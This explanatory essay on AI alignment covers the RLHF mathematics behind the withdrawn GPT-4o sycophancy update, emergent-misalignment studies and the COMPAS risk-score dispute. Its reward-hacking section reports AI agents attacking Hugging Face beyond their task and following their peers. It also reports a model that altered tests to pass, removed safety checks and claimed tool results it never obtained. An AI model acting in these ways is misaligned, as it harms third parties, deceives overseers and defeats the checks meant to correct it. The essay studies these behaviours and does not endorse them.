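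Both sides also have practical complaints. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for "justice" are too vague to guide the design of a system. Both complaints may be fair, but neither shows that the underlying problems differ.

Jha and colleagues class predictive policing as a harm from incompetence, in which the program learns biased or shallow patterns. But accurate data may not cure it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Ensign and colleagues showing that a runaway loop can occur even when police record crime accurately wherever they patrol. Suppose two districts each have five crimes a week, but the records start at 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. A program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded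 crime. After a week the records stand at 16 and 10, and after two weeks at 21 and 10. Every entry is accurate, but the patrol never visits the second district. The fault is in the program's objective, as it was in CoastRunners. This supports the continuous view for at least some social harms, though the flight-reservation system shows that others come from the owner's aims.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the frame more broadly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with people and institutions controlling how it is used. A model often cannot detect whether a request is harmful, because the same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put many defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. They also doubt that anyone would give great power to a machine that takes instructions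 disastrously literally, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs.

This is good advice about where to put safeguards, and it fits MYCIN, which hospitals never adopted despite its good results. But it relies on people noticing early failures and acting on them, which took years at St George's. A recent incident fits this view even less well. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which tests AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued, and one gave as a reason that its "peers" were doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that tighter restrictions would have stopped the agents. That may be true, but the agents had understood the instruction, so the problem was not that they took it too literally.

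### "Neither solvable nor sufficient"

Großmann argues against treating alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all. He thinks it has no single well-defined target, because people disagree and change their minds, and AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. He also warns against hindsight, because the claim that a machine was misaligned cannot be tested if any bad result counts as proof. Investigators should therefore use evidence from before the harm to establish what people wanted.

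Some researchers had already answered part of this. Gabriel and Keeling accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but replies that people must then agree on what is fair. Russell says in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in the field wants to install one universal set of values. His robot is uncertain about what people value, so it does not need such a set at the start, but it has to learn from their behaviour, which is incomplete evidence of their values.

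Großmann's second claim is that nobody can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet even a fixed target. He cites proofs that no procedure can check every sufficiently powerful program for such a property. As he acknowledges, these are worst-case results, and engineers can still verify particular systems under restricted conditions. His point about scale matters more in practice. If a chatbot fails once in a million conversations and holds 100 million a day, it fails 100 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are harmless, such as clumsy poems, but not if they are wrong doses.

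Finally, Großmann argues that aligned systems can do harm together. An assistant that helps one person write a comment to a government agency does nothing wrong, but millions of such comments could overwhelm the agency. He also cites experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse by ethical standards. He concedes that no such experiment has first shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned. This limitation does not affect the agency example, because the agency would still receive more comments than its staff could read even if each assistant served its user exactly as intended.

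## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and training on human approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model was flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI had trained the model partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that do not help them.

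### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that this objective does not necessarily match human values. A model that predicts text well can continue an insult as fluently as an apology, so developers train it further.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of RLHF in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip. After about 900 choices the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for scoring backflips. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

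The first step is to collect raters' comparisons of answers. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a job application letter that never mentions the job. Answer A praises the letter, and answer B points out the omission. A rater prefers A.

The second step is to train another program, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust it to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

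loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability, the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the first answer. Here is the comparison before and after an adjustment, with invented scores:

| | Score of A (preferred) | Score of B (rejected) | Difference | Estimated chance that a person prefers A | Loss |
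|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| After | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |

Other raters may disagree with the first. If 73 out of 100 prefer A, the average loss is smallest when A scores about 1 point more than B. If 95 prefer A, the loss is smallest at a difference of about 2.9 points. The scores therefore reflect how consistently people choose an answer, which may have little to do with how much good it does them. A correction that would save somebody's career gets no extra points if raters do not notice its importance.

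In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point:

value of an answer = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, the model can end up giving almost everybody an answer that most, but not all, raters prefer. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the model originally gives A 20% of the time, and A scores 1 point more than B, which corresponds to 73% of raters preferring it. If training reaches the best possible average value, it multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/β). The model then gives A 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 93% with β = 0.25.

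A very strong penalty would prevent this, but it would also prevent most of the improvement. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which optimising more strongly against a reward model first raised performance on a more trustworthy measure, then lowered it. The number of solved problems at the helpline rose and fell in the same way.

### Why approval is a proxy

Raters judge an answer when they read it, before its effects appear. The applicant who received praise feels encouraged, sends the letter and hears nothing back, and may never connect the silence with the chatbot. Even without flattery, raters can judge only what they see. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

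The qualities people want from AI in general may also differ from those they reward in a particular conversation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value when asked about AI. It also cites evidence that people comparing answers can favour one that agrees with the user even when it is no more truthful. Training on those comparisons encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

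### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

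Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 5 on the primary signal and 4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 2 and 8. The honest answer wins by 4.7 to 3.8 if thumbs ratings count for 30% of the total, but loses by 5 to 4.5 if they count for 50%. OpenAI did not give the real weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

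Users soon noticed the model's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes ChatGPT uncritically praising virtually any idea. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

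OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard sets of questions on skills and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said that the model felt slightly off |

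The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. These measures were close to the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them. St George's made a similar mistake when it tested its admissions program against the panel whose prejudices the program had copied. The only independent warning came from the expert testers, and OpenAI overruled them because users had responded positively.

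OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted quickly for a company, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days were long enough for many people to receive bad advice. Wiener warned of situations in which people cannot intervene in time, and those users can be in such a situation even when the developer can turn the model off.

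The update was misaligned even in the narrow sense. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the harm occurred, which is evidence that the company didn't want it. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in users liking the model, which could have made it more willing to believe the positive trial results, but it withdrew the update once the problem was clear.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI had a reason to keep some of this feedback, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the person giving the feedback often asked the question because they did not know the answer, whereas Wiener wanted an expert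 to judge his translation machine.

### How agreement affects users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 language models and then tested its effect on people. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

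In one of the experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were afterwards about 1 point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

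According to the earlier preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the other group received responses from a model that researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The study therefore compared approval with disapproval, and part of the difference may come from people doubting themselves after criticism they did not deserve. It also measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, rather than whether they later apologised. The study is better evidence that users reward agreement than it is of how much harm agreement does.

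People had trouble recognising the bias. They called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other model. In a related experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI system instead of a person did not reduce its effect.

Naveed and Fain included a more neutral comparison. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different standing instructions and measured how accurate it remained when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers:

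| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 8.7% |

They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with these versions and a mildly sycophantic one, and 198 others use them for feedback on emails. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But the two sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the model without special instructions, perhaps because that model already agreed with users so often. Used as a reward signal, these ratings would have penalised the most accurate version.

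The versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the emails. With about 50 people for each version, the studies could have missed small effects. The result still suggests that the harm depends on the task. Somebody complaining about the wrong headphones, as in one of the emails, can write a good complaint with a flattering assistant, but somebody deciding whether to apologise needs to hear the other side.

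A sycophantic model can mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains sycophancy as a biased choice of evidence. Suppose a person is trying to discover a hidden rule for sequences of numbers. The rule is that the numbers go up, but the person guesses that they must also be even. An assistant offers examples that match the guess, such as 2, 4, 6 and 8, 10, 12. These fit the true rule too, so the person becomes more confident without learning that 3, 5, 9 is also allowed. In the paper's experiment, people's confidence in their guesses rose on average when they used an ordinary GPT model with no instruction to flatter them.

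### Bad advice in one field, bad behaviour in others

OpenAI's update changed the model's manner across all subjects. Much narrower training can also have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment.

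Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with professional advice. They produced 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law, education and personal finance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 other questions. Copies trained on correct answers behaved normally. Those trained on incorrect answers in any of the fields often encouraged harm or crime. For example, a copy trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more of this behaviour than absurd ones.

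Other researchers found high rates of misaligned answers in smaller models. Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Wang and colleagues report that these models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and wrote coherently 99% of the time. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned. All the models they tested, from three families, were affected. The studies used different graders and thresholds, so these percentages do not show which kind of advice causes the most misalignment.

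Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o, using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They compared this activity before and after the bad training and found that one component had become much more active. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the badly trained copies made such answers less common.

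This suggests how the behaviour spreads. During its first training, the model learned to write like many kinds of people, including villains and satirists. Strengthening the components for such characters makes wrong medical advice more likely, which helps the model fit the new examples. The same components also influence its answers about money and power. The experiments on strengthening and weakening them are good evidence for this account, but it may be incomplete, because several other components, many related to sarcasm, had similar effects.

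In practice, the danger depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect health advice, 25% incorrect answers were enough to cause mild misalignment. For programming, the figure was 75%. Mistakes people had made naturally, such as bad solutions to maths problems, caused almost no misalignment as long as the model stayed coherent. But Paulo and colleagues found that about 300 of their wrong answers could do roughly as much damage as the full set. Removing the answers that a safety filter rated most harmful made no significant difference, so screening out answers that look harmful may not remove the ones that do the damage.

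### Repairing a model that many professions share

When MYCIN had a bad rule about streptococci, the rule affected only its advice on infections. Today a developer may offer the same language model to nurses, teachers and lawyers. If the model is trained on wrong health advice, the first sign could be a strange answer to a lawyer, who would have no reason to suspect a medical cause. A hospital that tested only the model's medical answers would miss that sign.

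The experiments used thousands of deliberately wrong answers, so they don't show that every error in a medical data set will corrupt legal advice. A firm that trains its own copy of a model on bad data changes only that copy. But a developer who changes the shared model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, changes it for every profession that uses it. It makes sense for developers to test the model in every important field after even a narrow change, and for each profession to keep checking the answers it relies on.

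Training that corrects a model in one area can also improve its behavior in others. Wang and colleagues further trained the model they had trained on insecure code, using 120 examples of secure code, after which almost none of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%, although the original fault had nothing to do with health.

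Researchers have also become better at preventing the problem. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary conversation, and only one became significantly misaligned, in 18% of its answers. Paulo and colleagues cite later work in which a penalty for moving too far from the original model, like the one in RLHF, kept the bad behaviour within its own field. They also cite a 2026 study in which Xiao and Aranguri reduced misalignment by filtering realistic training data. But Kaczér and colleagues, whom they also cite, compared several methods, including a penalty for moving away from the original model, and found that none could fully preserve the narrow behaviour while preventing the spread.

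### Reward hacking and the 2026 incidents

Wang and colleagues also studied a model that learned to cheat without being given examples. It was a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained on programming tasks with an automatic grader, which did not detect when the model altered the tests instead of solving the problem. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A version trained with a stricter grader hardly ever tried to cheat. The cheating was reward hacking, with an automatic grader rather than human approval as the faulty measure.

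The cheating model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 standard questions. But in other tests, it was more likely than the honest version to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that slowed its work. A test designed for one kind of misbehaviour can therefore miss other kinds caused by bad training.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Großmann notes that METR classed this as a misalignment incident. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. One would expect such an interest in the score from reward hacking, but it does not establish which part of their training caused the attack, or that human approval contributed to it.

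OpenAI's technical report, also published in August, shows how late the company understood what had happened. The attack on Hugging Face, which had no say in the agents' objective, took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts, so this decision suggests that the company now takes internal warnings more seriously. Holding back a release protects the public from a faulty model, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which the agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them.

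## Risk scores in criminal justice: the COMPAS dispute

American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program, in decisions about defendants' freedom. It gives each defendant a risk score that predicts whether police will arrest them again, which is a proxy for whether they will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that the scores were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. The figures supported both claims, and researchers soon proved that a program can meet both sides' standards of fairness only in special cases.

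### What judges see

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. By 2018 the program had scored more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). It uses 137 questions, which staff answer from the defendant's responses and criminal record. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* cites questions about whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of the questions asks about race.

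Most of the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire do not affect the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant explained that the great majority of the questions concern a person's needs, which matter for planning treatment and supervision. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company said that its formula for predicting crime includes education and employment but kept the calculation secret.

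COMPAS gives judges a score from 1 to 10 for each kind of risk, including the risk that a defendant will commit any new crime, commit a violent crime or fail to appear in court. It labels scores of 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. The scores rank defendants against other offenders, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of rearrest.

Judges in Broward County, Florida, mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, while judges in Wisconsin see them in a report they read before sentencing. Before trial, a court wants to know whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime. At sentencing, the court must also decide what punishment the person deserves, and it cannot determine that from a prediction of rearrest.

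### Rearrest as a proxy for crime

Courts want to prevent crime, but nobody has a record of every crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* quotes Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which defines the prediction target as a new offence within two years. Researchers who check the predictions have to count new arrests instead.

Many crimes never lead to an arrest. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending must therefore have committed crimes without being caught.

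This would matter less for comparisons between groups if police caught the same share of offenders in each. Suppose courts release 100 defendants in each of two neighbourhoods, and 50 in each commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch 30 of its 50 offenders, but catch only 15 in the second. A program trained on arrests would rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, though they offended equally often. Anyone who checked its predictions against later arrests would find them accurate.

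Chouldechova called this problem a key limitation of her analysis. The Broward data cannot show how much of the difference in rearrest rates between Black and white defendants comes from offending and how much from policing. Predicting only violent crime might help, since police solve more of it, but violent crime is rarer and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of COMPAS's predictions of violent reoffending came true.

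### Two ways to count the mistakes

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its main comparison used 7,214 people for whom it had two years of records. It treated medium and high scores alike, as predictions of rearrest:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
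| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among people who, as far as the police knew, did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. *Machine Bias* illustrated this with two people. A Black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter received a high score, but prosecutors never charged her with another crime. A white man with convictions for armed robbery received a low score and later broke into a warehouse. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the error rates are much better evidence than these two cases.

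Northpointe emphasized the figures in the last row, which show that a medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova also cites an analysis by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who found that each score meant about the same risk for both groups. In its reply to the company, ProPublica agreed that about 60% of those with higher scores in each group were later rearrested, but maintained that the errors affected the two groups unequally.

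The two sides calculated percentages of different groups. ProPublica looked at defendants whom police did not rearrest and counted how many had received a medium or high score. Northpointe looked at defendants with such a score and counted how many were rearrested. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has good reason to care about the first percentage. A judge cannot know what the defendant will do and needs the second to interpret the score.

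ProPublica made a mistake in preparing its data. It dropped people it could not follow for two years, except for some whom police had already rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the two error rates, because ProPublica calculated one only from people who were rearrested and the other only from people who were not. But it made the scores look more reliable than they were. With the same error rates and a rearrest rate of 36.2%, about 52% of people with medium or high scores would have been rearrested, compared with 61% in ProPublica's data.

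### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed how the percentages depend on one another. Four quantities describe how a program performs on a group:

- p is the share of the group that police rearrest, also called the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are rearrested. "Flagged" means that the program predicted rearrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the program did not flag.
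- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not rearrested whom the program flagged.

In a group of N people, police rearrest pN. The program flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes (1 − FNR)pN correct predictions of rearrest. For every PPV correct predictions, it makes 1 − PPV wrong ones. The number of people it wrongly flags is therefore (1 − FNR)pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by (1 − p)N, the number of people not rearrested, gives:

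FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for two groups of 1,000 people, but police rearrest 50% of group A and 30% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| Not rearrested but flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who are rearrested (PPV) | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
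| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

The program's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of those who will be rearrested. Yet among people who will not be rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. This can happen even if the program has no data on group membership. Because more people in group A will be rearrested, the program correctly flags more people in that group. At the same PPV, it also wrongly flags more people, and they come from a smaller number who will not be rearrested.

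In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. First, a given score should mean the same risk in both groups, so about 30% of the people who score 30% in each group should be rearrested. Second, people who will be rearrested should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who will not be rearrested should also have the same average score in both groups.

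A method can meet all three conditions in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, because a program that is always right makes no errors in either group. The other is equal base rates. If police rearrest 40% of each group, a program could meet all three conditions by giving everybody a score of 40%, though those scores wouldn't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of these cases. The proof applies to any way of producing scores, including a judge estimating risks without a computer.

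### What equal error rates would cost

The proof shows that some inequality is unavoidable, but people can still choose which kind to accept. Chouldechova calculated what it would take to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County to the rate for white defendants while keeping the PPV the same for both groups. The program would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants whom police later rearrested, compared with 28% in the real data.

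Another option, which she thought preferable in at least some cases, is to let the PPV differ. A court could bring the error rates much closer together by setting a different cutoff for each group. In the worked example, if group B had the same 40% false positive rate as group A and its FNR stayed at 40%, the program would wrongly flag 280 people in group B, up from 120. Of the 460 people it flagged there, only 180 (39%) would be rearrested, compared with 60% in group A. A judge would see the same warning for defendants in both groups, although the risk would be much lower in group B, and 160 more people could lose their freedom without any improvement for group A.

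A court would probably reject that version and try to lower the rate for group A instead. It could do this by raising the cutoff for group A, but it would then miss more people who will be rearrested. Which choice is better depends on how bad an unnecessary night in jail is compared with a crime that detention would have prevented. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. At 2.6, a court that only wanted to minimise total harm would flag anyone with more than a 28% chance of rearrest, since 1/(1 + 2.6) ≈ 0.28. At 15, it would flag anyone above about 6%. Two courts could therefore use the same score to justify opposite decisions about the same defendant.

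### Comparing COMPAS with untrained people

The people arguing over fairness assumed that the predictions were useful. To test this, Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, paid 400 people recruited online to each make predictions about 50 Broward defendants. The participants read a short description of each defendant, with details such as age, sex, current charge and past offences. They were right 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers for each defendant, the result was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, which was not a statistically significant difference. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well.

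Equivant responded that Dressel and Farid were wrong to say COMPAS used 137 inputs to predict crime. If the company is right, the program is less different from a simple formula than it sounded. But this correction is not a reason for defendants to accept a secret calculation when a public one with two inputs is about as accurate.

The comparison with people needs more caution. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then noticed how much the original design had helped participants, who learned after every answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get feedback that quickly, and they never learn what a person they jailed would have done if released.

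Lin and colleagues asked participants to predict which defendants in Broward County would be rearrested for violent crimes. Police rearrested 11% of the defendants for such crimes. Participants without feedback were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time, just as predicting that every pneumonia patient would survive was usually right.

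Ranking people by risk is a more useful test. Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions of one group of offenders in a southwestern state, including their employment and drug use. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, hardly better than the 50% expected from a random draw. The riskiest half according to LSI-R, another widely used tool, contained 74%. The study is good evidence that statistical tools can beat unaided people under conditions closer to those in court, though its participants were not judges.

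### What happens when judges use the scores

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated how much bail decisions could improve with better predictions. They faced a problem like the one in the Pittsburgh pneumonia records, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of defendants whom lenient judges released therefore gave some indication of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

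In the simulation, a machine-learning program cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. A defendant who would otherwise have spent weeks in jail might reasonably prefer the program to the judge. But the simulation replaced the judges' decisions with the program's, whereas real courts give the score to a judge, who can ignore it.

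Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how Virginia judges used risk scores at sentencing. The state introduced the scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. Judges changed their sentences in response but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

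In their working paper of the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that people who scored just low enough for a recommendation against prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above the cutoff. Yet judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. They were especially lenient towards young defendants, whose scores were often high because youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points.

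If the only aim was to prevent rearrest, the judges were making mistakes. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for their actions. Youth therefore led judges to be more lenient, even though it raised a defendant's risk score. Both can be reasonable, because the score predicts rearrest while judges also consider blame. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have misclassified some of this deliberate leniency as poor prediction. The bail simulation was designed to allow for judges' other aims, but it is hard to know whether it allowed for all of them.

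Human discretion did not make the system fairer in every respect. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the scores changed racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where scores had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Another reason, which testing the program alone would not have revealed, was that judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

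Judges also told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who commits another crime than for detaining someone who would not have. The first mistake may appear in the news, but nobody can identify the second. A low score might protect a judge who wants to be lenient from blame. This could explain why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia fell overall after officials added another score to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. The explanation is speculative, but it fits Wiener's suspicion that people use machines to avoid responsibility.

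### State v. Loomis

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sent Eric Loomis to prison after he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned that Loomis's COMPAS score indicated a high risk to the community. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the calculation was secret, that the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and that the program improperly took his sex into account.

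The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers about himself and dispute the scores, even though he could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers. It also accepted that including sex as a factor made the predictions more accurate. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report that contains a COMPAS score must include warnings that the calculation is secret, that the score is based on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned how COMPAS treats minority offenders. The report must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population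 and that users must keep monitoring its accuracy.

These limits keep a human judge answerable for the decision, which mattered to Weizenbaum, but they are hard to enforce. A judge swayed by a high score can usually find other reasons for the same sentence, such as a long criminal record, and may sincerely believe that those reasons were decisive. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far judges should adjust their view. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had struggled to get answers about how COMPAS worked.

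It was harder for Loomis to find an error than it had been for Collier, who exposed the penalties at St George's by changing two answers and asking for a second score. Loomis could check only his own answers, so he could not tell whether the program gave one of them far too much weight.

### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Risk scores have remained common in American courts despite the dispute. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes judges and parole boards as increasingly reliant on them over the previous decade. Virginia's judges, however, seemed to use their scores less over time. An *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) lists states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, including Alabama, Colorado, Idaho, Illinois and Oregon. Some of these states use it only for particular offences, and many of the tools are simpler than COMPAS.

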